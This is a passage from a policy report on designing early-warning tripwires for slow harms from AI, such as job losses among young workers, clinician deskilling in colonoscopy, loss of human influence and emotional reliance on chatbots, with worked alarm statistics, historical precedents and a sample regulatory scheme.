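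*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) studied payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, after controlling for shocks that hit whole firms. More experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such decline.

Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, puts the shortfall, compared with workers of the same age in less exposed occupations, at 19% in June 2026, up from 15% on the same measure in July 2025. (The original 13% was calculated differently.) Experienced workers still show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of economy-wide job losses, so a monitor that tracked only total employment would have missed the change.

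Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations therefore ended about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so a tripwire on it could fire even if no exposed occupation lost jobs.

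Firms mostly made the change by hiring fewer young people, not by letting more of them go, so an alarm on layoffs would not have gone off. Total employment in an occupation can also mislead. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023) points out that employment and wages may stay stable while some people lose their jobs, because firms hire others who work better with the new technology. Its example is bank tellers after cash machines arrived.

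### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. They tested several other explanations, and the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for remote work and exposure to rising interest rates. It also kept widening well after interest rates peaked.

The strongest evidence that AI contributed to the declines is which occupations they occurred in. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where people use it more to complement their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. High interest rates alone would not obviously produce that difference.

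There are also good reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, reports that other researchers found similar effects on hiring in the US and the UK from 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method since the researchers improved their data processing. This particularly weakens the original 13% estimate, which accounted for overall hiring in this way.

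Education is probably the most serious of these objections. If demand for graduates fell for some other reason, the exposed occupations would see the largest drop, and it would look like an effect of AI. But controlling for education could hide part of AI's effect if AI mostly does the work that graduates used to start with.

A profession that hires too few juniors in 2026 will be short of people with ten years' experience in 2036 unless others join later, whether the cause is AI or interest rates. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy than for predicting the shortage.

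### Which jobs count as exposed

The gap also depends on which occupations the researchers call exposed. Their charts use scores from Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 judge which job tasks AI could speed up. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) compares those scores with its own estimates, which draw on evidence about each task. Data entry keyers have an exposure score of 89% under the older method and between 39% and 52% under the newer one, depending on which AI model does the scoring.

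AI companies can measure use directly. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes how Massenkoff and McCrory match anonymised Claude conversations and business traffic to a US government list of job tasks. Their figure for data entry keyers is 67%. This measures pressure from one company's product, so it misses work that people do with ChatGPT or Gemini.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the employment gap appears under several exposure measures, which is reassuring. A tripwire, though, needs a fixed list of the occupations in each group, because moving an occupation from one group to the other could change the gap by itself. Even with a fixed list, the gap could narrow while employment worsens in both groups, because AI will start to affect the "less exposed" occupations as it improves. Publishing employment for each group separately would reveal this.

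The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* at least updates the main results every month, and it presents parts of the labour market as a leading indicator for the rest. US Census Bureau data show broadly similar patterns by age and industry, so regulators have a source that doesn't depend on one payroll company.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Evidence on professional skill is much more limited, and most of the debate concerns colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

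Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the same doctors worked with the software on some dates and without it on others. The researchers compared about three months before the introduction with about three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change.

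| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination did not change.

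Fortune (2025) reported that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected over-reliance on AI. But at almost the same time, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that this workload may have tired the doctors. That isn't certain, because they were no longer doing the screening examinations. A change in the patients seems at least as likely, since people from further down a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas.

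The last row of the table supports this suspicion. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before it was introduced, although that difference could be chance. In 20 randomised trials, such software raised detection by about 8 points on average. If the fall was real, either the doctors had become less attentive even with help, or the patients had changed. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because they compare it with doctors whom AI has already made worse. This could explain why the software seemed to add only 3 points, but not why detection fell with the software on.

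Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The difference matters for a tripwire because a doctor who has grown used to waiting for a box on the screen can probably start looking properly again within weeks, while a lost skill may take years to rebuild.

### Attempts to replicate the fall

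Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
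| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group showed a significant change between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any loss among them may disappear once they stop using it altogether.

The trial is good evidence against a large, lasting loss, but it does not rule out a moderate one. Across all 13 doctors, the results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 4 percentage points. For the experienced doctors alone, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, and the Polish fall may have come mostly from small growths, since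 detection of advanced adenomas did not decline.

A Japanese study comes closer to the Polish situation because its doctors kept using AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues analysed 4,712 examinations over three years at one hospital, where half the rooms had the software. Detection without AI did not decline, even among doctors who had started with high detection rates. But doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found better results in the later work of doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six doctors.

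*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The colonoscopy research doesn't establish that ordinary use of AI erodes the skill of experienced doctors. It also provides little evidence about step 4 in the hospital's chain, because every doctor in the Polish study had learned the procedure long before the software arrived. The next generation of doctors may be more vulnerable, but a three-month study of specialists can't show whether they are.

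### Measuring a society's capacity to cope

Detection rates show whether particular doctors can work without AI. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose asking a similar question about a whole country. They sort indicators into three groups:

- **Vulnerability:** background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
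- **Coping capacity:** the means to respond and recover straight after a shock, such as emergency services.
- **Adaptive capacity:** longer-term measures that reduce the risk or its severity, such as training more specialists.

They tried this on Australia for two risks, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Some results are easy to interpret. Only 15% of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024, which is clearly bad. Most are harder to interpret, because they had no ideal level and no comparable set of scores for other countries. Australia has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people and the OECD average is 4.6, but nobody knows how many a country needs to withstand an AI-assisted attack. One entry appears to be a grade from Claude, a B-minus for Australia's plan for chemical and biological incidents, judged against a NATO standard.

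The assessment also covers only one point in time, so it cannot support an alarm based on trends. Gandhi and colleagues leave over-reliance on AI, emotional dependence and loss of skill to future work.

The framework would need some changes to cover those harms, since a slow harm has no shock to recover from. A regulator could use a hypothetical shock instead, by asking what would happen if the AI became unavailable. For scan-reading, vulnerability might be measured by the share of hospitals that depend on one supplier, coping capacity by the share that could read urgent scans during an outage, and adaptive capacity by the number of trainees who learn to read scans without AI.

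*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents and tried it on Microsoft's public documents. It counts wide deployment and customers' dependence as contributions to vulnerability, and tools that help customers notice and fix failures as contributions to coping. This is useful because companies control many of the early steps. But public documents can show only what a company offers, and a customer who can switch an agent off may no longer have anyone who can do the agent's work.

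### Indicators of disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues propose economic, cultural and political indicators for the gradual loss of human influence. They include AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions AI makes, the share of popular culture AI creates, and AI's role in legal processes. Most of these indicators measure the pressure on human influence rather than how much influence people still have.

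Moon and Boudreaux write that no widely accepted metrics exist for this erosion, and they try to measure influence itself. They look at decisive coalitions, meaning groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. Their metrics are how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be, and who belongs to the smallest ones.

Suppose a committee of five people decides by majority. Any three members can settle a matter, and there are ten such trios. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten trios consists entirely of people. If AI takes a third seat, no all-human trio remains, and the three AI systems can outvote the two people. The smallest winning coalition has three members throughout, so measuring only its size would miss the change in its possible composition, most of which happens before AI has a majority.

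Few organisations give AI a formal vote, however. More often, a program draws up a shortlist and people choose from it. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control and treat it as a separate way for people to lose influence. A monitor that counted only the people taking part in the decision would miss it.

*Who's in Charge?* suggests how harm in single conversations could contribute to the wider process. If teams of people and AI outcompete people who work alone, but produce work that no longer reflects the values of the people on those teams, more and more of the economy's output will diverge from what people want. The rates that Sharma and colleagues measured would then measure an early step in this process, though nobody has shown that the later steps follow.

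Data are available for some of these indicators:

| Indicator | Kind | Data so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of job tasks people do with AI | Pressure | Usage data from AI companies |
| AI's share of GDP | Pressure | No separate category in national accounts |
| Share of major corporate decisions AI makes | Pressure | No regular series |
| Employment of young workers in exposed jobs | Weakening | Monthly US payroll data |
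| Conversations that could distort beliefs or choices | Weakening | Samples from one developer |
| Detection rate without AI | Remaining capacity | A few studies of one medical procedure |
| People's share of decisive coalitions | Remaining capacity | A formal model |

The data are weakest on remaining capacity.

### Testing an indicator before the harm exists

None of these indicators has passed the full test, because the harms they are meant to predict have not fully happened. Nobody has seen a whole profession lose the ability to work without AI, so nobody can count how often junior hiring fell before such a loss, or how often it fell and the profession was fine.

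Precedents from other technologies are one way around this. Fortune cites evidence from aviation that professionals relied too much on automation at the expense of safety, which makes a similar chain in medicine more plausible. But someone who expects no harm can cite bank tellers instead, and both examples are real. It would be fairer to list 30 past technologies before looking up what happened to the workers, then count how often an early indicator was accurate. Even then, AI may differ from all 30, because in the past displaced workers could usually move to tasks that machines couldn't do, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will eventually take over those tasks too.

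Withdrawing AI for a time gives more direct evidence. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work with and without AI in a random order. Such a trial needs about 820 examinations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and about 7,800 to have the same chance of detecting a fall of 2 points. The Norwegian study took more than three years to collect 5,000. A loss of 2 points a year would be serious within five years, so hospitals would have to pool their results to detect it.

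Outages are unplanned tests of how well people work without software. Gandhi and colleagues describe how a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines and media in July 2024. If an AI service fails in the same way, its customers could record which tasks stopped, how long staff took to resume them by hand, and how many mistakes they made. But trials and outages test only current staff, so a month without software can show that today's doctors still cope, but not whether anyone will be able to train their successors.

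Forecasts can help with the slower steps, as long as forecasters register them in advance and someone scores them later. The usual score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An indicator is useful if forecasts that use it score better than forecasts that ignore it.

Suppose forecasters try to predict which of ten professions will be short of experienced staff in 2030, and three turn out to be. One forecaster gives every profession a 30% chance and scores 0.21 on average, where lower is better. Another gives 70% to the three professions where junior hiring fell most and 10% to the others. If two of those three have shortages, along with one of the others, the second forecaster scores 0.15, so the hiring indicator helped. If only one of the three has a shortage, the score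 is 0.27, and the indicator looks worse than giving every profession the same chance. Ten professions are too few to tell whether the indicator works.

The last steps may take decades, so forecasters would mostly have to test each link separately, but they can study several at once. For example, researchers could study the early links at hospitals that have only just bought scan-reading software and the later links at hospitals that have used it for years.

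## Combining alarms and tying them to action

No indicator of slow AI harm has proved reliable by itself, so a regulator will probably have to combine several alarms. It also has to decide in advance what it will do when they go off.

### Either alarm or both

Suppose a regulator has two independent alarms for the same harm, each of which detects 60% of real cases and has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any year. If the regulator acts when either alarm fires, it detects 84% of real cases, because both alarms miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4), but its chance of a false alarm rises to 9.75% a year. If it acts only when both fire, that chance falls to 0.25% a year, but it detects only 36% of real cases.

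If a real case has a 2% chance of arising in any year, there would be 20 real cases in 1,000 years, and one alarm would detect 12 of them. It would also give 49 false alarms in the other 980 years, so only 12 of its 61 alarms, or about 20%, would be real.

| Rule | Real cases detected | Chance of a false alarm per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 60% | 5% | 20% |
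| Either of two | 84% | 9.75% | 15% |
| Both of two | 36% | 0.25% | 75% |
| At least two of three | 65% | 0.7% | 65% |

The last row adds a third independent alarm of the same quality. Requiring any two of the three to go off detects slightly more real cases than a single alarm does and gives about a seventh as many false alarms. Finding a third source of data may be more useful than arguing over whether to require either or both of two alarms.

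These figures assume that the alarms are independent, which alarms using the same data are not. Suppose both alarms rely on one classifier, and half of each alarm's false alarms come from updates to that classifier, which set off both at once. The chance of a false double alarm is then about 2.6% a year, ten times higher than if the alarms were independent. Even if the alarms still detect real cases independently, a double alarm is real only about 22% of the time, which is hardly more reliable than a single alarm.

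A developer's conversation data, a public survey and calls to a helpline would be much closer to independent, though a widely read story about lonely chatbot users might still skew all three. For each pair of alarms, it is worth listing what could set off both when the harm has not changed.

### How sure a regulator needs to be

Let $p$ be the probability that the harm is real, $L$ the loss that a response would avoid if it is, and $C$ the cost of the response. Acting is worthwhile when

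$$pL > C, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

A regulator with several possible responses should compare each one with the next milder one. With made-up numbers, that gives a ladder:

| Response | Cost | Loss avoided if the harm is real | Worthwhile when $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | €1 million | €20 million | 1/20 = 5% |
| Restrict the product | €16 million | €50 million | 15/30 = 50% |
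| Stop the product | €52 million | €90 million | 36/40 = 90% |

Restricting the product costs €15 million more than investigating and avoids €30 million more in losses if the harm is real, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is above 50%. If only one of the two independent alarms fires, that probability is about 9%, enough to investigate. If both fire, it is about 75%, enough to restrict the product but not to stop it.

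Suppose an investigation would then find confirming evidence in 80% of real cases and 5% of false alarms. Confirming evidence would raise the probability from 75% to 98%, which justifies stopping the product. Finding nothing would lower it to 38%, in which case the regulator should lift the restriction.

The rule also shows why waiting for proof can be a mistake. As a harm becomes structural, a response avoids less of it, so $L$ falls. If restricting the product three years later would avoid only €15 million of harm, it would not be worth its €16 million cost, even if everyone were certain the harm was real.

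People will disagree about $L$ and $C$. For jobs, GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* describes how overreacting could waste resources, while preparing too little could leave workers without support. A regulator can't remove that disagreement, but it can settle on estimates before an alarm fires, when nobody yet knows whom the estimates will favour.

### Watching species go extinct

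Conservation offers an example of monitoring without a plan for action. *Counting the books while the library burns* (Lindenmayer et al., 2013) describes 34 cases in which people monitored a species until it went extinct locally, regionally or globally. In 14 of them, nobody knew the cause. Eight had management or conservation plans, but many of these seem to have come too late.

They were searching for failures, so the 34 cases do not show how often monitoring fails. Their review of Australian recovery plans for threatened species gives a better idea of how often people plan a response. Only five of the 122 plans mentioned monitoring with defined points at which managers would step in.

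One of those five covered the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small bat. Its trigger was a confirmed, substantial decline, which led officials to move the bat to the "critically endangered" category. This did little for the bat, which is now believed to be extinct. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake by responding to an alarm with only a higher risk rating.

The greater glider, a marsupial, was common in Australia's Booderee National Park when ecologists began monitoring 134 sites there in 2003. They could see a substantial decline by 2005, and by 2007 they could find no greater gliders. A related glider had died out in the park in the late 1980s, but the monitoring programme still had no trigger points. The cause of the greater glider's decline remains unclear. Controlling foxes and other predators may have led to more owls, which eat gliders, or to more possums, which compete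 with them for tree hollows.

At the first sign of decline, Lindenmayer would have increased the surveys from one a year to three or four and started testing these explanations. An experiment proposed in 2012 would have tested them by reintroducing gliders, at a cost of about $160,000, but budget limits and other priorities prevented it. The cause of a slow AI harm will often be just as unclear when the alarm fires, so the planned response should include a method for finding the cause and money to pay for the work.

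Some monitoring is useful without a trigger. Mongabay's *Conservation collects more data than ever* (2026) reports on a list of 15 reasons to monitor nature, some of which, such as building public support, only make later action possible. Such a programme becomes a problem when people assume it will also protect a species.

### Warnings that obliged nobody to respond

Similar failures have occurred with pollution and dangerous products, often when powerful interests opposed action. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) collects such cases and finds that many lacked any institution or other mechanism for responding to early warnings.

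In 1925, experts warned that adding lead to petrol would probably damage people's health, and an equally effective alcohol additive was available. Countries began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s. For several decades there was almost no independent research, so most of the information came from the industry.

In the Japanese town of Minamata, officials identified a severe disease in 1956 and attributed it to waste from a chemical factory. The government neither stopped the pollution nor banned people from eating the fish. It did not accept that the factory's methylmercury was the cause until 1968, after the company had stopped using the process that produced it.

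The European Environment Agency also describes how fast-changing technology can escape regulation. By the time researchers have clear evidence of harm, the producer has modified the product and can say the evidence no longer applies. This is a particular danger with chatbots because companies release new models every few months. Tying the tripwire to effects on people rather than to a specific model would help.

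A regulator that acts on early warnings will sometimes be wrong, though there is little agreement on how often. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that critics had called overreactions and judged that only four were false alarms. About a third were real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. In one of the four false alarms, the US response to swine flu in 1976 caused some deaths.

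Cox (2007) argued in *Regulatory False Positives* that the criteria for an earlier version of this count classified many highly uncertain risks as real even when nobody had demonstrated any harm. The count also can't give a false-alarm rate, because it started from cases that critics had complained about, not from a random sample of precautionary rules. It does show that people sometimes dismiss a warning as a false alarm too soon.

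### The Sahm rule

Making the response automatic is one way to avoid inaction. The best-known example is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm created in 2019 as a trigger for government payments at the start of a recession. It fires when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) reports that the Sahm rule fired by the fourth month of each of the nine US recessions since 1960. It fired too early in 1959 and 1969, and in 1976 it fired without a recession. That record is impressive, but nine recessions are a small sample, and Sahm chose the rule after most of them had happened.

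People now mostly treat the rule as a recession indicator, but Sahm says in MIT Sloan's *Ideas Made to Matter* that "it's the checks that matter". In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, Sahm proposed lump-sum payments to every individual, totaling 0.7% of GDP. The payments would continue in later years if unemployment rose by at least 2 points in total.

Deciding this in advance saves time. In 2008, the US tax authority estimated that it needed 60 days to program its systems after Congress settled the details. Automatic payments can also prevent support from ending too early. The last broad stimulus after the 2008 financial crisis expired when unemployment was still 2.7 percentage points above its pre-recession level.

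The rule fired again in July 2024, at 0.53 points. GDP and employment were still growing, and Sahm doubted the country was in a recession. AEI's *Democrats’ Automatic Stimulus Proposals Undermine the Administration’s “Strongest Economy” Claims* (2024) pointed out that several bills would have started paying stimulus immediately. Under Sahm's own proposal, the government would have paid out roughly $200 billion.

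A stricter rule would give fewer false alarms, but Employ America's *Even if Sahm Rules Might Not Be Right This Time* argues that if a rule is designed never to give one, there is still a real risk of recession when it hasn't been triggered.

Sahm would automate only policies that have already proved cost-effective. The evidence for stimulus payments is fairly good because the government sent out the 2001 and 2008 payments in a random order, so researchers could measure their effect on spending. No response to slow AI harms has comparable evidence. For now, the safest steps to automate are cheap ones, such as starting an investigation or publishing data.

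Sahm also suggests a compromise that would suit more expensive responses. Congress would set the size of the payments and prepare the systems in advance. When the trigger fires, it would vote on whether to send the payments.

### Proposals to tie support to job losses from AI

Several American lawmakers have proposed responses to job losses from AI, but few of these proposals include a trigger. The most specific is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), large AI companies would pay the higher of 2% of the value of the tokens they sell (the small units of text that models process) or 3% of their AI revenue. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. The money would fund jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and care, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads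 Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, the bill specifies the U-4 unemployment rate, which includes people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them.

| Proposal | Stage | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Introduced in August 2026 and referred to committee | U-4 unemployment above 5% | Higher taxes on AI companies to pay for public jobs |
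| Senator Schatz's planned bill | In preparation in February 2026 | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | Grant programmes, regulators and others must prioritise employment |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Introduced in November 2025 | None | Major companies and federal agencies report AI's effects on jobs |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Proposed by September 2026 | None | Better tracking of layoffs and a study of rapid retraining |

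The second row comes from Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) and the third from Bloomberg Government's *Companies to Publicly Report AI Job Loss Under Bipartisan Bill* (2025).

Both triggers use total unemployment, which also rises in an ordinary recession. This doesn't matter much if the aim is to help people without work, but it makes the triggers harder to justify as a reason to raise a tax on AI companies.

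Triggers based on economy-wide job losses would miss the employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, because that gap has opened without such losses. A trigger based on the gap itself would be more sensitive, but companies could reasonably object that nobody has shown how much of it AI caused.

Unemployment insurance already pays out automatically whatever the cause, which The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* calls a good reason to strengthen it rather than invent something new. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* counters that the program's designers never meant it to carry the economy through a structural change. The program also generally requires a work history, so it would do little for young people whom firms never hired.

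Improving it may be difficult too. NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* reports that bipartisan commissions have recommended basic improvements since 1980, but many states' systems still fall short.

### Who has the data, and who has to respond

A company may see that a man talks to its chatbot every night for three months, but not that he has stopped seeing his friends. His doctor may notice the isolation but know nothing about the conversations. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". The asymmetry matters because developers have little reason to report what they see.

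Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers also can't observe what goes wrong when people run open-weight models (which anyone can download) themselves. They want reporting to cover every company between the developer and the user. They also think that New York's RAISE Act gives some of those involved a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports easier to file.

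The simplest way for a regulator to get data is to require developers to share counts based on an agreed definition. A count of distressed users reveals little about any individual unless the group is very small. But the regulator has to trust each developer's detector and choice of sample.

Giving independent researchers access would let them check both. The risk to privacy is much higher, because strangers could read conversations that people thought were private. Researchers could reduce this risk by running their software on the developer's own computers and taking away only totals. They would still need to read some conversations to find out whether the software works, preferably ones that users had agreed to share.

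Public surveys cover every product, including open-weight models, and people can refuse to take part. They can also include questions about friendships, sleep and work, which may never come up in a transcript. But some people won't recognise or admit their own dependence, and small changes are hard to detect. If 1% of 10,000 respondents are dependent on a chatbot, a rise to 1.2% could easily be chance, while a rise to 1.5% probably isn't. A developer that checks a million users could detect much smaller changes.

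Surveys and developers' counts complement each other, and their alarms are more likely to be independent because they come from different sources. Researchers would still need occasional access to check the counts. The European Environment Agency recommends opening all the evidence behind risk assessments, including industry data, to independent verification.

The party that has to respond may also be different. A developer can change its product within days but loses money by doing so. A regulator needs legal authority and staff to order the change. A sensible division is for the developer to supply data and carry out changes, and for the regulator to decide when changes are necessary.

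### When people correct the harm themselves

Sceptics of tripwires argue that people notice slow harms and adapt. If a law firm's junior staff can't draft a contract without AI, a partner will probably find out and change their training. Governments sometimes respond quickly too. According to PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk site, five of the case studies in *Late lessons from early warnings* show the benefits of doing so.

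Limits that come too early also do harm. Given the gains in the randomised trials, a hospital that removed its colonoscopy software to protect its doctors' skills might miss adenomas in about 80 more patients per 1,000. Two later studies did not find the loss of skill that the removal would be meant to prevent. Scheduling some unaided practice would be a better response to that evidence.

Ordinary correction is usually enough when the people harmed can see the harm, identify its cause, stop it and recover quickly. Someone who gets bad recipes from a chatbot will use a cookbook instead, and a regulator would only hinder that.

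Each of those conditions can fail. Parents couldn't see the effect of lead on their children. In Minamata, people knew they were ill but had no power to stop the factory. When hospitals lose their scan-reading skills, the people most at risk are future patients, who have no say in how doctors train today.

Correction can also be too slow. In the first section's example, the imaginary hospital's rate of missed tumours starts to rise only three years before its last teachers retire, and training replacements takes four years. Even if the hospital responded on the day the rate began to rise, it would finish training them a year too late.

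Emotional reliance on chatbots falls in between. Anyone can stop using a chatbot today, but a person who relies on one may be satisfied with it, as the high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations suggest. They may also find that old friends have drifted away. There is a good case for light monitoring but only a weak one for restricting chatbots in advance.

### A tripwire for emotional reliance on chatbots

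This tripwire is for one country. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real regulator would need a pilot study to set them.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| **Measures** | Developers' data: each month, the share of a random million weekly users who show signs of heightened emotional attachment. Survey: every six months, the share of 10,000 people aged 13 and over who have tried and failed to cut down on chatbots and see friends or family less because of them. |
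| **Baseline** | The average of the first 12 months for each measure, which then stays fixed. |
| **Alarms** | Developers' data: a CUSUM. Survey: a result at least 0.5 percentage points above the baseline, or above 3.5% whatever the baseline. |
| **Responder** | The national consumer-protection regulator. Developers with over a million weekly users in the country supply the data and carry out any changes. |
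| **Response** | One alarm: investigate and publish the findings within 90 days. Both alarms within a year, or a survey result above 3.5%: restrict the features most likely to cause reliance within 60 days, for a random half of users. If the comparison confirms that a feature does harm: withdraw that feature. |
| **Review date** | Two years after the baseline period ends, then every two years. |

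The survey question requires a bad outcome as well as heavy use, so it would not count people whose chatbot simply makes them less lonely. The developers' measure is weaker here because attachment isn't necessarily harmful. It can still give an early warning, and it triggers only an investigation unless the survey confirms a problem.

If the survey's baseline is 2%, its 0.5-point alarm would go off by chance in well under 1% of surveys. It would detect a rise to 3% almost every time and a rise to 2.5% about half the time.

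The 3.5% level is there in case reliance was already too high when monitoring began. It is based on the assumptions that 5% would be intolerable, that reliance could double in two years, and that measuring and responding take a year.

When an alarm fires, the investigators should first check whether a definition, a classifier or the mix of users has changed. Gomez and colleagues argue that judgements of severity should depend partly on who is affected, since the same conversation can do more harm to a child or to someone with psychosis. The survey should therefore include enough extra teenagers for a separate published figure.

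A developer might restrict a companion persona, messages that invite absent users back, or memory that tailors reassurance to earlier conversations. Restricting these features for a random half of users first would show whether they cause the reliance. If the restricted half see their friends no more often than the other half after six months, the developer can restore the features. Some users will be strongly attached to these features, so developers should give notice and phase in the restrictions.

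To avoid another case of monitoring without action, the restrictions should begin automatically after a double alarm unless the regulator publishes its reasons for not acting. Only totals would leave the developers' computers, and researchers would read conversations only with the user's consent.

An alarm would not make the review happen sooner, and the regulator would keep publishing results against the original baseline even if the reviewers changed the limits. The reviewers should assess whether the alarms pointed to real problems, whether the restrictions helped, and what users lost because of the restrictions. If several reviews show no real increase in reliance, the regulator could cut the survey to once a year or end the scheme.
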